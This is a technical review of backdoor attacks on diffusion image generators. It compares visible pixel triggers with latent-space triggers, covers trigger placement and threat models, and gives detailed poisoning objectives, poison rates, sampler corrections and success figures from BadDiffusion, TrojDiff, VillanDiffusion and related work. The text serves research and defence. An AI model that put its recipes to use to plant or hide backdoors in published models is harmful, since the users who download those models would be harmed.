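# Explicit image-level triggers and latent-space triggers in backdoored diffusion models: effectiveness against stealth

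## How diffusion models generate images and how a backdoor changes them

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image generator, is one example. A backdoored diffusion model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when the input contains a secret signal, called the trigger, it produces an image the attacker chose in advance, called the target. The attacker trains this behaviour into the model, and anyone who downloads it gets the backdoor without knowing.

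Some triggers are plain pictures, such as a grey box or a pair of eyeglasses laid over the input. Others are changes too faint for a person to see, or changes to a numerical representation that people never look at. *UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) states a common view in the field that recognisable patterns work very well but are easy for people and detection programs to find, and that weakening a pattern to hide it removes much of its effect. This trade-off may be a real constraint on attackers, or it may only reflect which triggers researchers happened to build and compare. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what the model does with its input and what the published scores measure.

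### From noise to image

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) describes the diffusion model that most backdoor research starts from. Its forward process adds noise to images, and a network learns the reverse process, which removes the noise.

The forward process takes a training image x_0, with pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1. At each step it shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve), in an amount set by a small number β_t that the designers fix beforehand. Sums of Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, so there is no need to run the steps one by one. A single formula gives the noisy image at any step t:

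x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

Here ε is a draw from N(0, I), an array the same size as the image whose entries are independent normal numbers with mean zero and variance one, and ᾱ_t is the product of (1−β_s) over all steps s up to t. As ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, the image fades into noise. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with β_t rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. This schedule reduces the image to about 28% of its original strength halfway through and about 0.6% at the end, so the final result is practically a draw from N(0, I).

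The network is trained to estimate the noise added to an image. The program picks an image, a step t and some noise ε at random, combines them using the formula above, and gives the network the result x_t together with t. The network outputs an estimate, ε_θ(x_t, t), and the program adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖².

A network that can estimate the noise in a ruined image can also generate new ones. Generation starts from an array x_T drawn from N(0, I), the initial noise, and repeats one update from t = T down to t = 1:

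x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t)·(x_t − ((1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t))·ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t·z

with α_t = 1−β_t. The bracket removes part of the estimated noise, and σ_t·z puts back a small amount of fresh noise at every step except the last. Different initial noise leads to different images. The update rule itself is replaceable: Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, describe a faster one, DDIM, which skips steps at some cost in quality.

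At the noisiest steps, an honestly trained network has been trained only on noise centred on zero, so its training does not specify how it should handle noise centred elsewhere. Truong and Le (2026) note in *TooBad* that stamping an arbitrary pattern, such as a stop sign, into the initial noise of a clean model will probably produce a faulty image, unlike the training data and far from any target the attacker might want. An attacker can train the network to respond to such shifted noise in a specific way while leaving its behaviour on ordinary noise unchanged.

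### Latent diffusion models

Running a large network over every pixel, up to a thousand times per image, takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reduce it by running the whole process on a smaller array. They first train an encoder, which compresses an image of H×W pixels into a latent array of h×w positions, and a decoder, which turns the latent array back into an image. The ratio f = H/h is the downsampling factor, and they tried values from 1 (no compression) to 32. With f = 4, a 256×256 image becomes a 64×64 latent array.

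The diffusion model then learns to remove noise from these compressed latents through the same guessing task. To generate an image, it draws noise of the latent's size, runs the reverse process on it, and passes the result through the decoder once. For text-to-image generation, a text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, which enter the denoising network's inner layers through cross-attention. This mechanism lets each part of the image draw on the relevant words.

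A latent diffusion model produces no pixels until the decoder runs, so a pattern added to the initial noise is not a pattern in an image. Some authors also call any noisy array a latent, even one the size of the image, so any comparison must first distinguish the several meanings of "latent space".

### What the backdoor adds

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) presented BadDiffusion, an attack in which the trigger is a pattern g added to the initial noise. Clean generation starts from N(0, I) and triggered generation starts from N(g, I), which is the same random noise with its centre moved by the pattern. The update rule is identical in both cases. In one demonstration, the trigger is a pair of eyeglasses and the target is a picture of a cat. The model generates faces from ordinary noise, but when the noise contains the eyeglasses, it generates the cat regardless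 of what the rest of the noise looks like.

To get this result, the attacker trains the network on a mixture of samples. Most teach the usual task, while a minority, the poisoned samples, teach the network to go from trigger-centred noise to the target. The poison rate is the poisoned share of the training set, and a low rate suits an attacker who can alter only a little data. Papers define this rate differently. Chou and colleagues divide the number of modified samples by the total. In *GoodDiffusion* (2026), the rate is a weight π in the training objective, which is (1−π) times the loss on clean data plus π times the loss on poisoned data. On average, this is much the same as Chou's definition. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the rate as a share of one victim class. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32-pixel images with 5,000 training examples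 in each of ten classes, its 10% rate would give 500 images a malicious target. That is only 1% of the whole set, so comparing this rate directly with those in the other papers would introduce a tenfold error.

Text prompts can also carry triggers, and many papers study such attacks. Han and colleagues exclude them because, they argue, a defender can remove the backdoor by cleaning the text encoder.

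### The attacker who publishes and the user who downloads

Chou and colleagues also supplied the threat model (what the attacker and the user can each do) that later work mostly adopts. The attacker has full control of training, including the data, the loss function and the settings. The attacker can fine-tune an existing clean model, meaning train it further, which takes less computation than training one from scratch. The attacker then publishes the result on a site such as Hugging Face, with claims about its training data and image quality. The user downloads the model, generates some images, and adopts it if their quality matches the claim.

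The user's check reveals little about a backdoor because it involves no triggers. It can even lead the user to choose a backdoored model over a clean one. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Chou and colleagues, the clean starting model scored 14.83 on FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better. Versions with a stop-sign backdoor at a 10% poison rate scored between 7.4 and 7.9.

Papers differ on how much more the user can do. Han and colleagues assume the user has a subset of the clean training data, and argue that their attack would survive even if the user had the entire poisoned training set and could run any defence on it. Truong and Le also count insiders and third-party fine-tuning services as possible attackers. Platforms offer limited help. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), Hugging Face has introduced model signing and automated scanning, but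 few publishers use them, and there is no standard integrity check across platforms. The SafeTensors file format stops a model file from running hidden code when someone opens it, but does not protect against malicious weights.

### Who supplies the input at run time

The threat model explains how a backdoor reaches the user's machine, but not how the trigger gets there. In ordinary use, the user's own software draws the initial noise, and the attacker has no access to it. This is Aiken and colleagues' main objection to earlier work. They argue that an attack that depends on editing the noise on a victim's machine has little practical value, however well the trigger is hidden. Their own attack doesn't require anyone to insert a trigger. When the victim uses the model to produce synthetic training images, the model produces subtly corrupted images of a chosen class at a rate the attacker sets.

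The objection is a good one, but it doesn't cover every case. An attacker can compromise the software that draws the noise, for instance through a malicious package, as *DiffusionHijack* (2026) describes. The attacker may also be a customer of a service that runs the backdoored model and accepts noise or images from users. Many uses of diffusion models also start with an image, which can contain the trigger. Chou and colleagues showed that a trigger in a damaged photograph makes a backdoored model return the target instead of the repaired photograph.

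These cases differ in who could notice a visible pattern. Hardly anyone displays the initial noise, so a grey box in it may go unseen, though a program that checks the array could easily detect it. A grey box in a submitted photograph is visible to whoever took, sent or reviewed the photograph. Poisoned training images can be inspected only if the attacker releases them or someone else collected them. Whether a trigger is visible therefore depends on who is looking and at what point, but papers often describe triggers as visible or invisible without specifying the viewer.

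### Measuring the attack and the normal output

Researchers judge a backdoor by how reliably the trigger produces the target (often called specificity) and how well the model still works without the trigger (utility).

For a fixed target image y, the simplest measure of specificity is mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the pixel values of the generated image and those of y. Chou and colleagues average this over 10,000 triggered samples. An MSE of zero means a perfect copy, but the scale depends on the target. In their tests, a model with no backdoor scored 0.106 against a target with a small pattern in one corner and 0.338 against a picture of a shoe, so an error of 0.1 means failure for the first target and partial success for the second.

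The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images patch by patch in brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 when they are identical. It matches a viewer's sense of similarity better than MSE does. Truong and Le found that when a backdoor failed, the model often produced black images with stray marks that scored deceptively well on both MSE and SSIM, so they excluded those values from their results.

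Attack success rate (ASR) avoids averaging. It is the share of triggered inputs whose output counts as the target:

ASR = (number of triggered outputs that match the target) / (number of triggered inputs)

ASR depends on what counts as a match. Truong and Le count an output as a match when its distance from the target image is low enough. When the target is a kind of object rather than one fixed image, a judge has to decide, and judges disagree. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of nine attacks, used two automatic judges to score EvilEdit, a text-triggered attack set to turn dogs into cats. The ASR was 37.1% with an image classifier as the judge and 61.1% with the multimodal model GPT-4o. Aiken and colleagues use ASR for a less direct measure, the attack's success on a classifier later trained on the generated images.

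For utility the usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A pretrained image-recognition network converts each image in a generated set and a real set into a list of features. With μ_g and Σ_g for the mean and covariance of the generated set's features, and μ_r and Σ_r for the real set's,

FID = ‖μ_g − μ_r‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_g·Σ_r)^{1/2})

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Identical statistics give zero. FID values from different papers do not mix well, since they depend on which real images and how many samples go in. Ho and colleagues scored the same CIFAR-10 model at 3.17 against the training images and 5.24 against the test images. The useful figure for a backdoor is the change in FID from a clean model that the same people measured in the same way.

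### Stealth as three separate questions

Stealth can't be measured by a single number, as effectiveness is by ASR, because it covers three independent questions: whether a person sees the trigger, whether a statistical test on the input flags it, and whether an inspection of the model finds the backdoor without a triggered input. Han and colleagues treat human inspection and defensive algorithms as different ways of detecting an attack. Lin and colleagues divide the algorithms into input-level defences, which look for suspicious inputs or models before generation, and model-level defences, which remove the backdoor from the network. *BadRSSD* (2026) uses a similar division. These categories don't match the three questions, since both works class the defence TERD as input-level even though it begins with trigger inversion, which reconstructs the trigger from the model alone. A trigger can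 also be invisible to a person but easy to detect statistically. For example, adding 0.1 to every value in a 32×32 colour array of standard noise makes no visible difference, because the noise itself typically varies by 1. But the average of those 3,072 values normally differs from zero by only about 0.02, so a program that simply computes the average will detect the change.

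## Where a trigger can be placed

The claim examined here is that explicit image-level triggers are more effective but less stealthy than latent-space triggers. Papers usually make the two parts of this claim separately. On visibility, Han and colleagues, among others, say that recognisable patterns work well but are easy to find. On location, papers such as *BadRSSD* argue that an attack acting through a model's internal representations can escape defences that look for abnormal outputs.

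Triggers differ in how easily a person can see them and in the array of numbers in which the attacker defines them. If a grey box in the pixels works better than an invisible change to a latent array, the reason may be that the box is visible, that it is in the pixels, or both. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to know all the places a trigger can go, then vary visibility and location one at a time.

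### Four places for a trigger

The first place for a trigger is a picture that the user submits for editing, repair or cleaning. Anyone who can send an image, or slip one into the victim's files, can insert a trigger this way without access to the software. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes such an attack, DIFF2, against models that clean images before they reach a classifier. The triggered image is a weighted average of the original x and a pattern r: x_r = (1−α)·x + α·r. By default the pattern covers the whole picture. Li, Pang and colleagues found a good balance between success and stealth at α = 0.06, where the original keeps 94% of the weight.

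Triggers in submitted images vary in how visible they are, and a fully visible trigger isn't necessarily suspicious. Li and colleagues also tried a 5×5 patch in the corner of a 32×32 picture, which anyone who looks can see. *Gungnir* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses the artistic style of the whole picture as the trigger. The style is also visible, but a painting-like picture doesn't look like an attack.

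The second place is the initial noise. A basic diffusion model takes no prompt or picture, only noise, so the early attacks on such models, including BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, had to put their triggers there. TrojDiff can use an entire picture of Hello Kitty as its trigger. The attacker has to reach the noise through compromised software or a service that accepts noise from customers. If anyone displayed the noise as a picture, TrojDiff's Hello Kitty or BadDiffusion's eyeglasses would be visible in it.

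The other two places are harder to reach because the model computes these arrays itself. One is the compressed latent of a latent diffusion model. To change it directly, an attacker has to run or modify the generation program between the encoder and the decoder. A person looking at the decoded image sees only any traces of the change that survive decoding. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) places a trigger there. Partway through generation with Stable Diffusion, the attack replaces the latent z_t with (1+w)·z_t + b, where w and b are learned and stay the same for every poisoned image. The attacker controls the generation program and uses it to make training images that put a backdoor in someone else's classifier, without backdooring Stable Diffusion.

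The encoder converts the whole submitted picture, so a trigger in it also reaches the compressed latent, though it may be weakened. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) reports that the encoder smooths away fine detail and so weakens triggers in pixels. The denoising network then responds to a pattern in the latent array, even though the attacker changed only pixels.

The last place is the network's internal features, the activations its layers pass to one another. To write a trigger there directly, an attacker must interfere with the computation while it runs, and an attacker with that much control could swap the finished image instead. This may be one reason examples are scarce. *Lazy Layers to Make Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models More Traceable* (2024) described triggers in intermediate layers as under-explored. It mentioned an earlier proposal to use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of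 a network, as the trigger, but noted that this is incompatible with diffusion processes.

| Place | Who can insert the trigger | What a person could see | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels of a submitted image | Anyone who can send or alter the image | Anything from an obvious patch to nothing unusual | DIFF2 (Li and colleagues); Gungnir (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Initial noise | Whoever controls the noise-drawing software, or a customer who may supply noise | A pattern under grain, if anyone displays the array | BadDiffusion (Chou and colleagues); TrojDiff |
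| Compressed latent | Whoever runs or modifies the generation program | Nothing before decoding; afterwards, any traces left in the image | The latent trigger of Xiang and colleagues, aimed at a classifier |
| Internal features | Whoever can alter the network's computation as it runs | Nothing directly | Little explored |

A trigger can also be placed in the text prompt, which is a separate input channel. It may be a fixed word or a meaning that many differently worded prompts share, as in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026).

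### Why "latent" is ambiguous

In a model that works directly on pixels, the initial noise has the same shape as an image. Chou and colleagues define the BadDiffusion trigger as a picture, with a mask that marks the pixels it covers, and stamp it on the noise. They also call every noisy array from x_1 to the starting noise x_T a latent "of the same dimensionality as the data". In statistics, a latent variable is any quantity in a model that nobody observes directly. A pair of glasses stamped on the starting noise is therefore both a pattern in image form and an input in what the paper calls the latents.

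The overlap between image-level and latent-space triggers disappears in a latent diffusion model, because the latent array is smaller than the image and its values are not colours. An attacker who wants to use an image of glasses as a latent-space trigger has to shrink or encode it first, and the result may not look like glasses.

Researchers have labelled BadDiffusion in several incompatible ways. Li and colleagues say that BadDiffusion and TrojDiff activate their backdoors in the latent space, whereas DIFF2 works in the input space. *BadRSSD* classes both BadDiffusion and TrojDiff as image-patch attacks. Zhang and colleagues list the trigger for both as "Noise" in their comparison table, but elsewhere describe BadDiffusion's triggers as patch-based. *Parasite* (2025), which presents an attack that uses steganography (hiding a message inside an image), calls BadDiffusion's method a noise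 offset. It also partly attributes the success of existing defences to earlier triggers' usual reliance on visual features. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) comes closest to a full description by referring to conspicuous image triggers in the input noise.

BadDiffusion's triggers work very well. Their success supports the claim that image-level triggers are the effective kind if the triggers are labeled as image patches, but counts against it if they are labeled as latent-space triggers. A reader who sorts attack success rates from several papers by each paper's own labels could therefore reach either conclusion.

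Li and colleagues had a practical reason for their wording. They argue that Elijah, a defence that reconstructs a trigger and tests it on random noise, is a poor fit for DIFF2, whose trigger acts through a submitted image. Where a trigger enters is separate from what it looks like, so a clear description should include both. For example, BadDiffusion's glasses are an explicit image-level trigger by form, and the attacker inserts them in the initial noise.

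### Latent objectives with ordinary triggers

Some attacks are described as "latent" because of what happens during training, even though their triggers aren't placed in the latent space. In *Semantic-Guided Latent Space Backdoor Attack* (2024), for example, the trigger is in the text prompt, and the attacker uses the latent space to identify the target's visual features.

The attacker has to put *BadRSSD*'s trigger in the pixels at run time, although the paper states that the trigger is embedded in a latent space. To make a poisoned sample, the attacker adds a patch of random noise to the lower-right corner of a picture, and the paper's illustrations show the trigger as a grey box. The training objective uses the latent space, which comes from principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to compress data by keeping the directions in which it varies most. Training moves the compressed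 version of the poisoned picture onto that of the target.

BadRSSD compares its attack with BadDiffusion and TrojDiff using what it describes as consistent triggers, and reports that its own attack is much harder to detect. If the triggers were alike, their location can't explain the difference, and the training method is the more likely explanation. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that moving a trigger into a latent space hides it.

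The location of the altered weights can also be confused with the location of the trigger. *BadBlocks* (2025) plants a backdoor by training only the most vulnerable blocks of the network. This determines where the model stores the backdoor, but an attacker could combine it with a trigger in any input. If an attack has "latent" or "layer" in its name, readers can locate its trigger by checking what the attacker must change at inference.

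### Imperceptible triggers in pixels

Some triggers, such as the one used by Han and colleagues, are defined in pixels but are too faint to see, so they are neither visible image triggers nor hidden latent ones. A conventional trigger g replaces the pixels under a mask M, so a picture x becomes M⊙g + (1−M)⊙x, where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Han and colleagues instead add a weak pattern τ across the picture, giving x + ε⊙τ, where ε controls the pattern's strength. Both formulas operate on an image-shaped array, and Han and colleagues describe their work as pixel-level trigger generation.

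Other attacks do the same in the initial noise. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* learns faint triggers through optimisation. Truong and Le also optimise an imperceptible trigger, choosing one that brings a clean model's output closer to the target before any backdoor training. None of these methods needs a compressed latent. Their triggers are in the same place as the grey box, but are as hard for a person to see as anything in a latent space. If they work as well as the grey box, a trigger doesn't need to be visible to be effective, and if they work worse, a move to a compressed latent can't be the cause.

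A trigger in latent space can be large. Xiang and colleagues start w at random values between 0 and 1, so their trigger multiplies latent values by up to two before any learning. They still require the finished image to look normal to a person. Researchers therefore have to measure the size of a latent change separately from its visibility in the decoded image.

Their experiments also come close to the comparison needed to test the claim, because they compare invisible latent triggers with existing invisible pixel triggers. With visibility roughly equal, the latent triggers raised the attack success rate by 46.43% on average. This goes against the usual ranking, but the attacked model was a classifier, so the result may not carry over to a backdoored diffusion model.

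How pixel and latent triggers compared also depended on the pictures. Xiang and colleagues measured a clean classifier's confidence in the correct class after they added a trigger. They argue that lower confidence helps the attack because it pushes a classifier in training to rely on the trigger. On ImageNet-10-S, confidence was 0.45 for generated pictures with pixel triggers, 0.38 for generated pictures with latent triggers, and 0.33 for original photographs with pixel triggers. On a second dataset, of pets, latent triggers gave the lowest confidence, 0.23, compared with 0.30 for pixel triggers on generated pictures and 0.29 for pixel triggers on photographs.

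## How models learn explicit triggers, and how well they work

The most thoroughly measured explicit triggers are pictures in the initial noise, such as BadDiffusion's grey box and eyeglasses or TrojDiff's Hello Kitty. The attacker links such a picture to a target by changing the noisy examples used in training. The design of those examples affects how strong the picture has to be, how many poisoned samples the attack needs, and which samplers it works with.

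### Two routes through one network

The attacker adds a second forward process to the ordinary one. It begins at the target and ends in noise centred on the trigger instead of on zero. The network learns to reverse both processes, and the starting noise determines which one it reverses.

In BadDiffusion, the second process has this mean at step t:

√ᾱ_t·y + (1−√ᾱ_t)·r

Here y is the target and r is a clean training image with the trigger pasted over part of it. The noise around this mean has the same spread as in ordinary training. With the usual schedule, halfway through, the mean is about 28% target and 72% triggered image, and by the last step it contains almost none of the target.

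The formula is easier to read if every array is measured from r instead of from zero. Writing x′_t for the noisy array at step t, it becomes

x′_t − r = √ᾱ_t·(y − r) + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

This is the ordinary forward process applied to the difference between the target and r. BadDiffusion therefore changes only the centre of the diffusion process.

The user's software runs the standard update rule, which is designed for noise centred on zero, so Chou and colleagues compensate in the training objective. The training target is the noise ε for a clean sample and ε + c_t·r for a poisoned one, where c_t simplifies to √(1−ᾱ_t)/(1+√α_t). This factor is about one half at the noisiest steps and falls almost to zero near the end of sampling. The network learns to include part of the trigger in its noise prediction, and the standard rule removes that part along with the real noise.

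In training, r combines the trigger with many different photographs, which probably teaches the network to rely on the trigger and ignore its surroundings. At run time, the starting noise contains the trigger but no photograph.

Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, build the second route differently. They mix the trigger δ with the noise instead of adding it on top:

Trojan noise = (1−γ)·δ + γ·ε

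The weight γ ranges from 0, which gives the bare picture, to 1, which gives ordinary noise. In the main experiments γ is 0.6, so Hello Kitty appears at 40% strength under noise with 60% of its normal standard deviation. A noisy training sample is √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·((1−γ)δ + γε), where x_0 is an image from the target class.

TrojDiff also requires the attacker to have more control at run time. Its network learns to output plain ε, and a special sampling procedure applies the correction for the trigger. The attacker must run that procedure to activate the backdoor, whereas in BadDiffusion the attacker only has to change the starting array. TrojDiff's success rates therefore apply to an attacker who controls both the noise and the sampler.

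### Why networks pick up patterns in noise

A denoising network's task is to estimate the noise in its input, so any regularity in that noise helps it. Deng, Ye and Guo (2026), in *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input*, point out that a network can reduce its error by learning what images look like and treating the remainder as noise, or by learning patterns in the noise itself. The network may also do both, because its input contains both the image and the noise.

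To isolate the second way, they replaced the training photographs with arrays of independent random values, so the network had nothing to learn about images. If the noise also has no structure, no network can reach an average error below about 0.184, and theirs reached 0.187. They then drew the noise from simple number generators, such as one that computes each number from the previous one with a fixed formula, and rescaled the values to follow the usual bell curve.

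Networks trained on this structured noise could get their error below 0.184 on new noise from the same generator, but it rose above 0.184 on ordinary noise. A network trained on ordinary noise did no better when tested on structured noise. Shuffling the numbers removed most of the advantage, so the networks had been using the order of the numbers, not just their distribution.

Two models trained on structured noise also generated better images from the same kind of noise than from ordinary noise. Backdoor attackers deliberately use this dependence through the trigger. Deng and colleagues describe TrojDiff's trigger as a learned cue that carries information about the image the network has to recover, because training repeatedly pairs the trigger with the target data.

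This mechanism doesn't require the pattern to be a picture a person would recognise. The generators' patterns were rules connecting successive numbers. But the experiments used small models trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so they don't show how faint a pattern a large model could learn.

### How much poisoned data BadDiffusion needs

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a clean CIFAR-10 model for 50 epochs (passes through the training set) with each of two triggers, a grey box and a stop sign, both 14×14 pixels. They paired each trigger with five targets: a shoe, a hat, a small corner pattern, the trigger's own pattern in its original place, and that same pattern shifted. The table gives the range over these pairs.

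| Poison rate | SSIM with the target, all ten pairs | FID on clean noise, stop sign | FID on clean noise, grey box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 0 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| 5% | 0.27–0.65 | 8.1–8.8 | 8.2–9.9 |
| 10% | 0.92–0.99 | 7.4–7.8 | 8.4–11.0 |
| 20% | 0.99–1.00 | 7.7–8.4 | 8.1–12.9 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 7.7–8.1 | 8.4–20.1 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 7.2–8.0 | 12.3–55.4 |

Chou and colleagues' conclusion that 5% is enough in most of these settings is generous, since reliable copying begins at about 10%. At 5% the outputs clearly move towards the target, but an average SSIM between 0.27 and 0.65 is far from reliable copying. We also can't tell from the average whether every output was partly right or some were perfect and others failed.

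The 5% rate works with longer training. When Chou and colleagues trained from scratch for 400 epochs with the grey box, SSIM reached 0.999 for the corner pattern and 1.000 for the hat, compared with 0.42 and 0.31 after fine-tuning. Normal images were worse, with an FID of about 18 instead of 9.9 and 8.5. A minimum poison rate is therefore hard to interpret without the length of training.

The two triggers also differ in their effect on normal images. With the stop sign, FID stays near 8 even when 90% of the samples are poisoned, but with the grey box and the corner target it rises to 55. Chou and colleagues suggest that a very simple trigger makes training more likely to collapse. Both triggers are plain, visible patterns, so explicit triggers don't always degrade normal images this much.

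For larger images, they fine-tuned a model of 256×256-pixel CelebA-HQ faces, using the eyeglasses trigger and the cat target. At a 20% poison rate, MSE fell from 0.385 in the clean model to 0.003, and FID improved slightly from 8.43 to 7.43. With the grey box trigger and the hat target, MSE fell only from 0.252 to 0.066 at the same rate, and reached 0.001 only at 30%. These face experiments tested no poison rate below 20%, so they don't establish that large images need more poisoning than small ones.

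### Other samplers and other models

BadDiffusion works poorly when a faster sampler replaces the original one. With the stop sign as both trigger and target and a 10% poison rate, the MSE rose from 0.009 under the original sampler to 0.128 under DDIM, only slightly better than a clean model's 0.148.

In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) attribute the failure to a difference in randomness between samplers. The original sampler adds fresh noise during sampling, but DDIM in its usual setting and many other fast samplers do not. Without fresh noise, a sampler gives the network's estimate half the weight, so it removes only half as much of the trigger as BadDiffusion intended. Their remedy is to double the trigger correction in the training objective.

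VillanDiffusion turns this into a general framework. It writes the mean of the second forward process as

α̂(t)·y + ρ̂(t)·r

where α̂(t) says how much of the target survives at step t and ρ̂(t) how much of the triggered image has entered. A third function, β̂(t), sets the spread of the noise. From these functions the framework computes the necessary correction and divides it by 1 + ζ, with ζ = 1 for samplers that add noise and ζ = 0 for those that don't. BadDiffusion is the special case with the original noise schedule and ζ = 1.

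The attacker still has to choose ζ during training, before knowing which sampler the user will run. When Chou and colleagues lowered the randomness of DDIM, a sampler whose randomness is adjustable, the error fell for a model trained for ζ = 0 and rose for a BadDiffusion model. If a trigger fails, the sampler may simply not match the training, and the same trigger could work with another sampler.

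With the matching correction, the grey box and stop sign triggers worked on CIFAR-10 under all the fast samplers in the study. Chou and colleagues again say a poison rate of about 10% is enough. At that rate, SSIM ranged from 0.58 to 0.98, depending on the sampler, trigger and target. At 20%, it was at least 0.93 in every case.

On CelebA-HQ they report success at a 20% poisoning rate, with FID rising by about 25% to 85%. They expect longer training to reduce this increase. Some samplers still failed at this rate. With the stop sign and the hat, UniPC gave an MSE of 0.244, almost the same as the clean model's 0.252. In the earlier BadDiffusion experiments on the same faces, FID improved, so the damage to normal images depends on the training and sampling set-up as well as on the trigger.

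The framework also covers score-based models, a related family that adds growing amounts of noise without scaling down the image's pixel values. The attack was weaker on these models. SSIM stayed between 0.28 and 0.55, and raising the poison rate from 5% to 30% made little difference. Chou and colleagues report that the best balance was a 70% success rate with FID 12.7% higher, which required adding training samples that showed the trigger alone. They also attacked a latent diffusion model, but only at much higher poison rates.

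### A blended picture against a corner patch

BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion mostly target one fixed image. TrojDiff also targets whole classes of images, and its experiments compare two shapes of explicit trigger under otherwise similar conditions. The first is a Hello Kitty image blended into the entire noise array. The second is a white square in the bottom right corner, one tenth as wide as the image. The square keeps 10% noise, so each of its values is 0.9 plus a small random amount.

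Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of target. The in-domain target is a class the model already generates, such as horses on CIFAR-10 or smiling faces with makeup on CelebA. The out-of-domain target is the handwritten digit 8, and the single-image target is a picture of Mickey Mouse. In the table, DDPM is the original sampler.

| Data and sampler | In-domain ASR, blend / patch | Out-of-domain ASR, blend / patch | Single-image MSE, blend / patch |
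|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DDPM | 90.1% / 79.3% | 99.3% / 99.8% | 0.000010 / 0.000015 |
| CIFAR-10, DDIM | 87.3% / 81.5% | 97.6% / 98.7% | 0.000022 / 0.000058 |
| CelebA, DDPM | 96.9% / 92.4% | 99.2% / 99.7% | 0.000010 / 0.000266 |
| CelebA, DDIM | 95.4% / 91.0% | 98.3% / 99.4% | 0.000107 / 0.000595 |

An image classifier determined which generated images counted as successes. It recognised 90.0% of real horse photographs from the test set, so the blended trigger's 90.1% matches the rate for real horses. The rate for real images isn't a strict upper limit, since on CelebA the triggered faces scored 96.9% and real faces 89.6%.

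Which trigger works better depends on the target. The blend is better by 4 to 11 percentage points for in-domain classes, while the patch is better by about one point or less for the digit. The model also copies the single image more accurately with the blend, though both errors are tiny. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how visible either trigger is. The blend covers the whole array at 40% strength, and the patch covers less than 1% of it at nearly full strength, so neither is obviously more conspicuous. The comparison therefore can't show that a more visible trigger works better.

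The in-domain attack may be harder partly because both routes lead to similar pictures. A triggered run that drifts onto the clean route still produces a plausible CIFAR-10 image, but not a horse. The training data also differ. The in-domain attack draws its triggered examples from the horses in each ordinary batch, about one image in ten. For the digit, Chen and colleagues add a separate set of target images half the size of the ordinary batch. The two ASR columns therefore reflect different amounts of poisoning, but within each column the blend and the patch share the same conditions.

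Neither trigger harmed normal output much in these tests. On CIFAR-10 with the original sampler, the backdoored models had FIDs between 4.59 and 4.81, compared with 4.60 for a clean model fine-tuned for the same number of steps.

The backdoor appeared quite abruptly during training. With the blended trigger, DDIM sampling and horses as the target, ASR rose from 0% after 20,000 training steps to 85.9% after 50,000, and levelled off at about 100,000. A normal CIFAR-10 model would produce a horse about one time in ten, so the 0% ASR suggests that the early triggered outputs weren't ordinary pictures.

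### How strong the trigger has to be

TrojDiff's γ allows a more direct test because it changes a trigger's strength without changing its shape or location. Chen and colleagues varied γ for the blended Hello Kitty trigger on CIFAR-10, with horses as the target. ASR was highest at γ = 0.6, the setting in the table. At γ = 0.9, where the Hello Kitty image contributes only 10%, ASR fell to 83.4% with DDPM and 79.1% with DDIM, and some outputs belonged to other classes. At γ = 0.3, where it contributes 70%, traces of Hello Kitty remained in the generated images.

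Success therefore rises with trigger strength only up to a point. It also falls gradually as the trigger weakens. Cutting the trigger to a quarter of its default strength lowered the success rate by 7 to 8 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues attribute the loss at γ = 0.9 to overlap, arguing that Trojan noise then looks so much like clean noise that the model struggles to tell them apart. But overlap doesn't seem to explain the whole loss. In clean noise of CIFAR-10 size, the average of the squared values seldom differs from 1 by more than 0.08. At γ = 0.9 the average is about 0.82 at most, because γ shrinks the noise as well as the trigger. Almost every starting array therefore contains enough information to distinguish the two. The network may be slow to learn to use this information, since mistaking a faint trigger for ordinary noise adds little to its error.

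The same arithmetic shows that changing γ alters both the spread of the noise and the strength of the picture, so the network in this test could be responding to either. An experiment that held the spread constant, as BadDiffusion does, would measure the effect of strength alone.

Chen and colleagues argue that a trigger as strong as γ = 0.3 leaves too little randomness for the model to learn from. Deng and colleagues caution that the γ results don't establish that a strong trigger makes the network learn the trigger image (Hello Kitty) instead of the target (horses). Traces of the trigger in the output could also come from a network that has learned the target data well but fails to remove the whole trigger.

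Setting γ = 0 inside the corner patch makes it completely white, which is a more extreme case. Chen and colleagues compared this with their usual 10% noise, using attack precision, the share of outputs that fall within the range of real target images. For the digit on CIFAR-10 with DDPM, precision dropped from 75.3% to 40.1%, and an abnormal grey patch appeared in the corner of the images. For Mickey Mouse, MSE rose from 0.000015 to 0.0024. For horses, precision hardly changed (72.7% to 73.2%).

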